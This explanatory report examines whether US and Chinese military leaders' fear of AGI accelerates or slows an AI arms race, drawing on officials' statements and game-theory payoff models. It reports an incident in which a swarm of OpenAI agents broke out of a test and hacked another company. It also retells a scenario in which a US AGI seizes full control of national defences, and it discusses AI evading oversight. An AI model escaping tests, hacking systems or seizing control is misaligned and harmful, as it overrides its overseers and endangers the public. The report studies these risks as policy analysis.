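# Does military leaders' recognition of AGI as a threat speed up or slow an arms race between the United States and China?

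## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Experts disagree about when it will arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here. The armed forces of the United States and China have to plan for it, and their leaders' conclusions could change how fast it comes. Leaders who see AGI as a threat might press for their own country to build it first, or they might press for everyone to slow down.

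Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Some researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI, because AI systems that can do AI research could help to build better successors, which would do the research better still. Defence planners care about this "intelligence explosion" because the state that got there first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more cautious. A state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks, at a cost that beat the alternatives, and sometimes that would not work. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the phrase in an American statement may not carry the narrower meaning.)

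Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report's experts think this could happen if systems become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Lawmakers and researchers still disagree about what counts as loss of control.

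### Two kinds of fear

"AGI is a threat" can mean that the other state will gain a dangerous advantage from AGI (fear of the rival) or that AGI endangers everyone, including whoever builds it (fear of the technology). Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to AGI: a rival may overtake you, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of what they build. Military planners have always worried about a rival's lead, but the worry about losing control of the weapon itself is much newer, and officers' training prepares them less well for it.

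A question from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, shows how the two can conflict. He asked how the United States should respond if its competitors handed decisions to "Terminators" that decided faster than people, even if they decided badly. A commander who expects such machines to decide badly has good reason not to use them. But if she also expects the enemy to use them and win by deciding faster, she has a reason to use them anyway. Work was asking about battlefield automation, but a leader weighing AGI faces the same choice with more at stake.

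Many people hold both fears. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons and is now a vice president at CNAS. He told TIME that he worried both about adversaries getting powerful AI and about accidents with it. He called this a minority view among national security officials, who tend to put staying ahead of competitors first, though that is one informed insider's impression. The two fears can also combine. A leader who fears that the rival will rush and lose control of its own system could see that as a reason to get there first or to seek a deal.

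### Who the military leaders are

In the United States the president is commander in chief. Below him the secretary of defense, a civilian, runs the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), and other civilian officials shape its policy and budget request. The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the most senior uniformed officers and include the chiefs of the services. Their chairman is the president's principal military adviser but commands no forces. The service chiefs organise, train and equip their services, so they have a large say in what the Pentagon tries to buy, but Congress decides whether to pay for it. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was working "shoulder to shoulder" with the chairman to win a $1.5 trillion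 budget. Congress had not then passed even the ordinary part of that budget.

Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to study AGI specifically. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a panel of "top brass" that would examine AGI's military implications. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) summarises the final law, which set deadlines of April 1, 2026 for creating the committee and January 31, 2027 for its report to Congress. The committee is to assess both the risks of AI and what adversaries are doing with it.

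China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party and answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The commission's powers, including command of the forces and senior appointments, are ones that the United States divides among the president, the defence secretary and the service chiefs. The minister of national defence meets foreign counterparts but commands no troops in that role. No legislature constrains the commission as Congress constrains the American military. Scharre worries that PLA officers would field a drone with a high failure rate if Xi told them to. Outsiders can also learn less about Chinese generals' doubts about AI, because the generals mostly raise them inside the Party, while American generals may voice theirs in open testimony.

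Private firms, rather than the armed forces, build the leading AI models in both countries, and they do it for profit. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), points out that the leading companies are not building weapons. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge sees a familiar fight for market share among a handful of American and Chinese firms, and considers it misleading to treat that fight as one between their governments. Military leaders therefore affect the pace of AGI mostly indirectly. They can place orders with the firms, or advise a head of government who can regulate them, subsidise them or leave them alone. The firms' goals matter too, and CNAS finds that AGI is a less central goal for China's AI community than for Silicon Valley.

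### From belief to a rival's response

A military leader's fear of AGI can change the speed of an arms race only through a series of steps. The leader has to believe that AGI is dangerous, in one sense or the other. That belief has to shape the advice he gives and the budgets he requests, and his superiors have to act on them. The rival has to notice those actions and interpret them. It may then build more, hold back or offer talks, which gives the leader new evidence. The process can stall at any step. Superiors may ignore a frightened officer, or a budget may grow without the rival drawing any conclusion about AGI.

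The trouble that arises in the later steps is called a security dilemma. What one state does to be safer makes its rival less safe, and the rival responds. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard definition in 1978. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, later pointed out that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter the rival, and that the harm depends on how the rival reacts. During the First World War, for example, Germany took up chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much.

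The rival's interpretation is especially uncertain when the evidence is a budget. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", mostly government-owned computing centres (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview*, 2026). A Chinese analyst who read only that request would see a large military commitment to AI and miss how uncertain the funding was. The administration had tied the money to reconciliation, a procedure for passing spending by simple majority in the Senate, and lawmakers of both parties were reluctant to approve it that way. By November the prospects for approval were "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*.

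### What counts as faster or slower

Funding is the easiest sign of acceleration to observe, and deadlines are another sign. Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to buy and deploy drones and robotic systems. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) gives October 1, 2027 as the target date for activating it, though Hegseth expects to finish sooner. Growing secrecy is also a sign. The same Pentagon request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", with one sentence of explanation and a note that the details are classified, so a rival has to guess at them and may overestimate the program.

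Skipped tests are harder to see from outside and perhaps more informative. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, the US programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused the April 2000 crash that killed 19 service members. Government investigators blamed schedule pressure, and the programme's manager cited a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. A skipped test therefore shows haste, but showing that a rival caused the haste takes further evidence.

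Budgets also need to be compared with what a state would have spent if its leaders had not been alarmed about AGI. The Pentagon's $53.6 billion request for drones, for example, rests on lessons from recent wars, which would be reason enough to buy drones even if nobody had heard of AGI.

Slowing down can mean a pause, in which developers stop work they would otherwise have continued, or a limit on what they may build or where armed forces may use it. Talks count only once they lead to an agreement that both sides keep. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping told their officials to set up a channel for discussing AI, but this did not require any laboratory to slow down.

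It is also easy to confuse how fast companies develop more capable AI with how fast armed forces adopt existing AI. A general can speed up adoption with little effect on development.

### Whether an arms race exists

In ordinary usage, an arms race is when two states each speed up work on a military capability because the other does. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025, Scharre said that military AI was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense and described an "adoption competition" instead. He reasons that the US and Chinese militaries will have roughly the same AI, so the advantage will go to whichever force reorganises itself to use it well. A lead of six to twelve months for American laboratories means little if the US military is five years behind the frontier in adopting their technology, and he suspects the lag may be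 closer to ten.

As evidence, he said that AI made up about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, citing a Bloomberg count that was already a couple of years old. Senior officials may call AI their top priority, but at that level of spending, he said, "that's not even a priority." *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) makes his case at more length, using a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. For Wallace, an arms race requires two or more states to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of pressure from their rivalry. He treated real growth of 4 to 5% a year as normal, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10% and may reach 20 or 25%.

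The 1% figure is out of date. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, puts the 2027 request for AI and joint command and control at $58.5 billion. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives a lower figure for computing alone. The shares below are each amount divided by the total budget.

| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of defence budget |
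|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, estimate | AI-related research and development | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2027, request | AI supercomputers and related infrastructure | nearly $30 billion | about 2% |
| 2027, request | Government-owned AI infrastructure, over several years | $46 billion | about 3% |
| 2027, request | AI plus joint command and control | $58.5 billion | about 4% |

The rows measure different things and overlap, so they do not form a trend line. The later rows are also requests. The House's budget resolution would allow only $60 billion of the $350 billion that the administration wants through reconciliation, largely for munitions and current conflicts. Even so, the Pentagon is now asking for several times the share that Scharre cited.

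Total spending poses a different problem for his argument. Based on MeriTalk's figures, the 2027 request would raise the Army's budget by about 23%, the Navy's by 24% and the Air Force and Space Force's by 38%, before inflation. If Congress approved it, that growth would pass Wallace's threshold. It still would not be an AI arms race, because most of the money is for things other than AI. Wallace's definition also requires similar growth in China, with the rivalry causing it in both countries.

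Wallace's test also misses most investment in AI, because it counts military spending and most of that investment is private. Two governments could race to AGI by removing regulations on their companies, and little of that would appear in a defence budget. Rendall and colleagues, who regard the race as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States, treat the Trump administration's promise to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" as part of the danger.

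Scharre thinks the competition can be dangerous even without an arms race. He expects pressure for ever faster decisions in combat, with each side automating more because the other has, and he is willing to call that an arms race in speed. In 2021 he also warned that armed forces that merely believe they are in a race may field AI systems before they finish testing them.

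## What American and Chinese military leaders say they fear

The Pentagon's civilian leaders have little doubt that they are in a race. In January 2026 Hegseth sent his senior officials and commanders an AI strategy in which the Department of War (2026) commits to becoming an "AI-first" force. He expected military AI to be "a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins".

He also weighed that race against the danger from the technology itself, and judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Hegseth did not define alignment, which can mean agreement between departments, but in a memorandum about AI he probably meant the technical sense of getting a system to do what people intend. If so, he told his commanders to accept the risk that AI systems might not do what their operators want, because he thought falling behind would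 be worse.

Hegseth has ordered that the forces get the newest commercial models within 30 days of release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. That leaves little time to test a model that may behave differently from the one before it. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed, and asked officials to judge risks "as if we were at war". One of his seven priority projects would use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for everything from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it.

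Hegseth wrote of "adversaries" without naming China, and he did not mention AGI. He used the phrase "AI arms race" only once, in a passage about designing systems so that engineers can swap parts quickly. Most of the document concerns the adoption of existing models, though it could also affect development by giving companies that want the Pentagon's business another reason to release new models often. The fear behind it seems to be that American forces will be slow to use AI, rather than that China will build AGI first. Hegseth may have been more specific in the classified annex.

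### What Congress wants the Pentagon to study

The public push to study AGI specifically came from Congress. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, *S. 2604* (2025), to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. Congress included the committee in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 and renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but kept AGI among its duties.

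Many of the committee's members are serving officers. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, the deputy secretary of defense, a civilian, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair it. The other members include the second-in-command of each service and the civilians who oversee weapons buying, research, intelligence and the budget. The committee must meet at least once every three months until its mandate expires at the end of 2027.

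Congress told the committee to address fears about both the rival and the technology itself. Its members must examine whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and prepare ways to defend against an enemy that uses it. They must also consider how commanders can keep oversight of AI and how people can override it. The guardrails they propose must preserve "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical", which gives the Pentagon considerable discretion. They must also estimate the money, staff and infrastructure that advanced AI will require, so their study of the risks could lead them to argue for a larger budget.

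The law is better evidence of what legislators worry about than of what officers believe. AGI was a minor topic even in the act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's analysis for a legal institute counts nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Hegseth issued his strategy three weeks after the act became law and mentioned neither the committee nor its subject.

### How officials answered a call to slow down

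In September 2026 Pentagon officials had to respond directly to fears about AI, because the heads of AI companies had started to voice them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on September 12 urging developers to improve their models more slowly, MeriTalk reports. Two months earlier a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company. According to the L.A. Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

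Cameron Stanley, the civilian who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, replied on September 23, hours before Xi arrived in the United States for a summit. He granted that any new technology carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

Stanley's phrase, "unilateral disarmament", is a serious objection to American laboratories stopping alone. But Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* describes Amodei's essay as calling for a global slowdown, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause together. Stanley's objection does not apply to either proposal. He also said that the American technology sector was ahead and would stay ahead, and a country so sure of its lead might be able to risk some delay. He could fairly reply that the lead is short. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't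 Be Won by the Best Model* gives estimates that Chinese open models are three to seven months behind the best American ones.

Another official, who had recently left a senior post, compared giving up a single AI system to unilateral disarmament, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays New York Times reporting. The system was Mythos, which Anthropic makes for finding weaknesses in software. The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, kept testing it while the Pentagon was trying to drop Anthropic as a supplier in a dispute over limits on military use. The comparison is easier to defend in this narrower case. Agency officials said they would find it much harder to repair flaws in American military systems without Mythos, and they were also using it to look for flaws in Chinese and Russian networks.

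Troy Meink, the civilian secretary of the Air Force, agreed with Stanley. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian report that relays Politico, reports that he called winning the AI race probably among the most important things the United States has to achieve, for its economy as well as its defence. In February, according to the Department of War (2026), he called deterrence in the Indo-Pacific the biggest challenge "by far", because China was modernising its forces so quickly. In September he spoke of AI-enabled threats while presenting plans for uncrewed aircraft and, by 2032, thousands of autonomous attack weapons for special operations forces, as ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design* reports. These speeches suggest that he is worried about China's armed forces and AI in general, and not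 necessarily about AGI.

Népszava also reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that the Pentagon is as threatened as any other organisation by a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages systems. He said the department can be very good at assessing risks but has so far avoided assessing this one.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, came closest to dismissing the danger outright. Two days before Amodei's essay, he responded to Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), Michael describes such talk as a "doom loop" and groups it with fear of data centres and of change. He allowed that AI might do harm, but thought that the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with the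 government could limit it, and he treated the alarm mainly as a public mood. The Defense Department posted a graphic in the same spirit that promoted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophes from AI.

These officials agreed with the president. When a reporter asked Trump in September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any," Sanger and Volz report. He was concerned that the country would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win. He later called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. He has also relabelled AI as "super intelligence", a term Croxton (2026) explains for military readers in *'Super Intelligence'*, but given these remarks, the new name does not indicate that he now fears superintelligence in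 the older sense. Vice President JD Vance has been a little more guarded. In May he warned Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI, according to Stassis (2026), in *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*. His advice concerned how officers should use AI and would not require anyone to build it more slowly.

### What the most senior officer said

All the serving officials quoted so far are civilians. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke to an Air Force association on September 16, four days after Amodei's essay. Military Times' *US military must adapt as formations will be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems* (2026) reports that he told his audience to assume autonomous systems would hunt American formations while the enemy jammed their signals and tracked their movements in real time. MeriTalk's *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested,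 Technology-Driven War* reports him saying that the advantage will go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first, and that AI and cyber capabilities are speeding up change more than anything else.

Caine fears what enemies can do with AI that already exists. His examples came from recent operations. In June, uncrewed vessels guided by AI helped to rescue the crew of an Army helicopter that crashed near Oman. In Ukraine, some drones use computer vision to continue towards a target after jamming has cut their link to the operator. Caine does not discuss AGI or loss of control in either account of the speech. He expected people to remain in charge, because better networks and more autonomy would be of little use without leaders whom the troops trust.

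The Ukrainian drones show how an officer can give up some control without thinking about AGI. Once the link is gone, the operator cannot call the drone back. The drone is still doing what he sent it to do, so he has not lost control in the sense that worries AI researchers. But he accepted being unable to recall it because the enemy was jamming him, and a commander under similar pressure might accept the same for a much more capable system.

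Caine wanted weapons and requirements to move more quickly and industry to deliver faster. "We can buy almost anything in life, but we cannot buy time," he said. A general could want that whatever he thought about AGI. His speech also can't be taken as the view of the combatant commanders, who lead American forces in the field. The officers responsible for nuclear weapons or cyber operations have their own reasons to worry about a system that acts in unintended ways.

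### The dissenters

Most of the people who make loss of control their main argument speak from outside the chain of command. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, gave the clearest version in a May 2025 talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025). He argues that there are two races. One is the competition with China for economic and military power. The other is the race towards AGI itself, in which he sees humanity competing "against time, against our own creations". He thinks the United States has to win the competition with China without causing an AGI disaster, and that "conflating these races invites catastrophe".

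He holds both fears strongly. He expects that if states believe AGI will give whoever gets it a permanent advantage, they will be tempted to go to war before a rival succeeds. He also believes that no army could defeat a superintelligence that had escaped human control and no treaty could bind it. He would therefore tighten export controls, prepare to deter attacks, and get AI to the troops in months instead of years. He would also fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, have the government secretly test models for signs that people could lose control of them, and seek a "grand bargain" with China, because he thinks countries can at best survive a race to AGI, not win it. If all that failed, he would consider nationalising the companies.

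The United States would probably struggle to run hard in one of these races while holding back in the other, because the same companies, chips and power stations serve both. Beall wants many more data centres and warns that the country could be 64 gigawatts short of electricity by 2030. If the government made up that shortfall, laboratories could use the power to train the systems he fears. He would presumably reply that the tests and alignment research reduce the danger as capabilities grow, and that Beijing is more likely to bargain with a strong America. That may be right, but it depends on the safety work keeping pace, and he says that nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI that people can reliably steer.

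Ben Zweibelson, a retired Army officer and military theorist, goes further in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for the Marine Corps University Press. He urges military leaders to stop treating AGI, by which he means what others call superintelligence, as an extension of existing arms races and to see it as a contest over whether civilisation survives. He thinks most military theorists miss this because they were taught to assume that new technology changes how armies fight but not war itself, and that people will always direct war.

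Zweibelson's doubts about control start from how developers make AI models. Engineers can find the broken part when a car's brakes fail, but if an AI system in the car makes a fatal decision, they cannot identify the part of the model responsible, because its billions of parameters were produced by training and not designed one by one. He expects this problem to grow until developers cannot understand an AGI's code and today's methods of correcting it stop working. The difficulty is real in current models, but he supports his prediction about AGI with arguments and no experiment.

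He opens with an imagined history in which the two fears reinforce each other. By 2030 the United States and China both have AGI. The American system insists that only it can stop a Chinese attack, and it asks for unrestricted access to the country's defences. On May 27 it takes full control of them. Within 12 hours the Chinese system judges this to be an almost certain threat and responds, and the two destroy nearly all advanced technology on Earth. Everyone in the story still fears AGI, but the Americans hand it control because they also fear China. The story assumes systems far beyond any that exist, but the sequence of motives is plausible enough to take seriously.

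Zweibelson still wants the "Free World" to win the race to AGI, and he does not ask the United States to hold back. He also wants the winner to avoid the dangers that would remain. A general who agreed with the whole article could use it to ask Congress for more money.

### What China's military has said

There is much less public evidence about the PLA. China's leaders have written about AI in war for years, but usually in general terms. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government said "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, meaning war in which AI is part of the sensors, the weapons and the command system. Xi told the Party congress in October 2022 that China should develop uncrewed and intelligent forces faster. Neither statement was about AGI. They show that Xi wants the PLA to adopt AI quickly, much as Hegseth wants the American forces to.

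In December 2021, Chinese diplomats submitted a paper to a UN weapons conference asking states to keep weapons that use AI under human control, and in 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These positions could come from a fear of the technology or from a wish to restrain the United States, which leads in it. They could also reflect the Party's demand for obedience from the army above all else, which gives its leaders reason to distrust any system that might act on its own, whether or not they believe in AGI.

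Officers and military scholars publish their own ideas in PLA journals and in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. These articles can show which subjects the Party allows them to discuss. They are a poor guide to what the Central Military Commission believes, because a signed article may be one officer's opinion and editors decide what appears. Neither an alarming article about machines escaping control nor the absence of such articles would prove what the commission fears.

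Outside analysts have therefore had to infer China's aims from its policies. CNAS used four "lenses", or ways of interpreting events in China, to judge whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. Its analysts concluded that China's approach was best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. They found that AGI was becoming a higher priority in Beijing's AI policy but thought it might never become the main goal.

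Stanley and Meink speak as though both countries were pursuing the same goal. If Beijing mostly wants useful AI throughout its economy and armed forces, an American slowdown limited to the most advanced models would give China less of an opening than they suppose. But Beijing's priorities could change, and a visible American rush towards AGI would be one reason. CNAS also lists loss of control among the ways AGI could shift power between the two states. On that view, even a general who cared only about the balance of power would have reason to worry about his own side's system.

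In their March 2026 threat assessment, as reported by The Cipher Brief, American intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030. They described a national strategy in which autonomous drones are entering service quickly and civilian AI companies are helping to modernise the PLA. The 2030 date is less alarming than it sounds, because China's government had already set that target in a 2017 plan, when few officials anywhere were discussing AGI.

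Ambition to lead in AI is also weak evidence of fear, since a state may want to lead because it is afraid of falling behind, because it wants economic growth, or for both reasons. The agencies' judgement is an American reading of China, and an analyst who began by assuming that Beijing was on the defensive would read the same signs differently. The size of the technical gap between the two countries is uncertain too. Carlos Perez, a security specialist whom The Cipher Brief interviewed, points out that China has models it has not released, so the gap could be larger or smaller than public comparisons suggest.

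### Which fear dominates

The table sorts the main speakers by position and by what they have said in public. A dash means the accounts of their remarks contain nothing on the point.

| Speaker | Position | Fear of the rival | Fear of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Head of government | Not winning in AI | Denies it |
| Pete Hegseth | Civilian, serving | Adopting AI too slowly | Ranks it lower |
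| Cameron Stanley | Civilian, serving | Disarming while China continues | Grants that risks exist |
| Troy Meink | Civilian, serving | Losing the AI race | – |
| Emil Michael | Civilian, serving | – | Rejects the "doom loop" |
| Dan Caine | Uniformed, serving | Enemy forces that use AI | – |
| Mark Beall | Civilian, former | China's rise, and war over AGI | Superintelligence beyond control |
| Ben Zweibelson | Officer, retired | An authoritarian state with AGI | AGI beyond understanding |
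| Xi Jinping | Head of the Party and the military commission | Not stated; wants faster adoption | Wants people to control nuclear use |

The serving American military leaders clearly fear China above all, and none of them proposes to slow down. They mostly fear China's armed forces and today's AI. Only Beall and Zweibelson discuss AGI as a danger in itself, and they too want the United States to stay ahead.

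Several things could explain why the alarm about control comes from former officials. Officials may worry more than they admit while they work for a president who calls the danger a hoax, and speak up only after they leave. The people who worry most may also be more likely to leave, or those who stay may have seen classified evidence that reassures them. Public statements cannot show which explanation is right. The occasion matters too, because Caine and Meink were addressing an audience that included the companies they buy from, and speakers trying to hurry suppliers have a reason not to voice doubts about the product.

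No comparable judgement is possible for the PLA. The record is consistent with leaders who fear falling behind the United States, leaders who fear losing command of their own machines, or leaders who have hardly thought about AGI as something separate from other AI. American officers will soon have to be more explicit, because when the steering committee reports in January, the deputy secretary must publish everything in its report that is not classified.

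## How fear changes the incentive to race

Hegseth told his commanders that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. To reach that view, he had to compare the risk of losing a race with the risk of losing control of an AI system, and assume something about what rivals would do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes such assumptions explicit. It can show which beliefs would have to change before a leader who wanted to race had a reason to stop, but it leaves out most of politics and cannot forecast what Washington or Beijing will do.

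People who think an AI race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers at RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, developed this thought experiment in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Police hold two partners in crime in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept silent. In an arms race, each state does better by building weapons, whether or not the other does, though both would prefer that neither did.

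In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts his partner will wait for the stag. If he expects his partner to go after a hare, he should do the same, because waiting alone would leave him with nothing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

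If a general learned that China was holding back, he would have a reason to race in a prisoner's dilemma, since he could now win easily. In a stag hunt, the same news would give him a reason to hold back too.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates. Two states each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to AGI or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to a state, mutual restraint 70, and a rival's victory 0. If anyone loses control of AGI, both states get −100. One racer causes loss of control with probability q, and two racers with probability 2q, because either hurried project can go wrong. If both race and keep control, each wins half the time.

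Suppose the rival holds back. A state that also holds back gets 70. A state that races gets 100 with probability 1 − q and −100 with probability q, which averages 100 − 200q. Racing is therefore better when q is below 0.15.

When the rival races, a state that holds back gets 0 if the rival keeps control and −100 if the rival loses it, for an average of −100q. If the state races too, it can expect 50 when both keep control and −100 when either loses it. The average is then 50(1 − 2q) − 100(2q), or 50 − 300q, so racing is better than holding back as long as q is below 0.25.

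| q | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70 | 90 | −5 | 35 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.20 | 70 | 60 | −20 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 0.30 | 70 | 40 | −30 | −40 | Restraint always best |

Below q = 0.15 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race even though each would be better off if neither did. Between 0.15 and 0.25 it is a stag hunt, in which a leader would hold back if her rival did but would still race against a rival who raced. Above 0.25, restraint is best whatever the rival does. At q = 0.30, a state that joined its rival in racing would raise the chance of disaster from 30% to 60%, and an even chance of winning if disaster were avoided would not make up for the added risk.

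The 0.25 threshold depends on the assumption that a second racer adds to the danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, assumes instead that only the winner's AI matters, so joining a race does not make disaster more likely. Holding back while the other side races then makes sense only if disaster is certain. The post acknowledges that this result changes if the loser's AI can also escape control. That seems the more realistic assumption for two large projects running at once, but the bottom row of the table holds only if it is true.

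### When the rival's victory is a disaster too

So far, a state whose rival wins loses only the prize. Many people who urge the United States to race think it would lose far more. Suppose instead that the rival's victory is worth −100, the same as loss of control. Katzke and Futerman also treat the two as equally bad. They assume that states care above all about survival, which makes being at an enemy's mercy as bad as anything that could happen.

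A state that holds back against a racer now gets −100 whether or not the rival keeps control. If it races too, its chances of winning and losing cancel out when both keep control, and its average payoff is −200q. Racing is therefore the better response to a racer whenever q is below 0.5, the point at which two racers would be certain to lose control. The leader who put q at 0.30, and who would previously have held back whatever the rival did, now races if she expects the rival to race.

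The 0.15 threshold stays the same, because the rival cannot win a race it has not entered. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same result. In this model, fear makes trusting the rival more dangerous, but it gives a state no new reason to race against a rival that is holding back.

How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same depends on how much it would lose from each mistake. At q = 0.20 under the original payoffs, a state loses 10 points by racing against a restrained rival (60 instead of 70) and 10 by holding back against a racer (−20 instead of −10). The mistakes are equally bad, so the state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will. If the rival's victory is worth −100 to the state, holding back against a racer loses it 60 points (−100 instead of −40), while racing needlessly still loses it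 10. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is then the better choice only when 10p is greater than 60(1 − p), or when p is above about 86%.

A leader who becomes more afraid of the technology therefore has more reason to hold back, but one who becomes more afraid of the rival needs better evidence that the rival will also hold back before she can risk it. A briefing that made her more afraid of both might not change her policy. Mark Beall's plan to strengthen American forces and also bargain with China makes sense for someone who thinks he is in a stag hunt with a partner he distrusts.

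Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of a rival outweighs fear of losing control. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will go ahead, and it considers a Chinese success as bad as a loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival would choose the 10% risk, even though that risk extends to everyone on Earth.

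Valuing mutual restraint at 70 also assumes that the restraint will last. A general who expected China to break an agreement within a few years would value mutual restraint less. At a value of 60, the prisoner's dilemma would extend up to q = 0.20.

### When only one side is afraid of the technology

Leaders in the two countries may disagree about q. Suppose that, under the original payoffs, Washington puts it at 0.30 and Beijing at 0.05. Washington then holds back and Beijing races, regardless of what the other does. Beijing expects a payoff of 90 and Washington expects −30. If Washington is right about the danger, its restraint has still cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 30%.

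The United States would hold back alone only if it were very afraid of the technology and not very afraid of China. If it put q at 0.20, it would race once it realised that Beijing was going to. If it considered a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, it would race even with q at 0.30. None of the serving American officials cited above has expressed the combination of fears needed for restraint. A frightened government would do better to persuade its rival that the danger is real, but the rival might suspect a trick to slow it down, particularly if the warning came from the country in the lead.

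A similar split can occur when the two sides agree about the danger but one is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, models a front-runner and a laggard who each choose to race or pause. It varies the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. In one of the four resulting scenarios, the front-runner is so likely to win that it can pause, but the laggard sees an opportunity and races. Both are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level.

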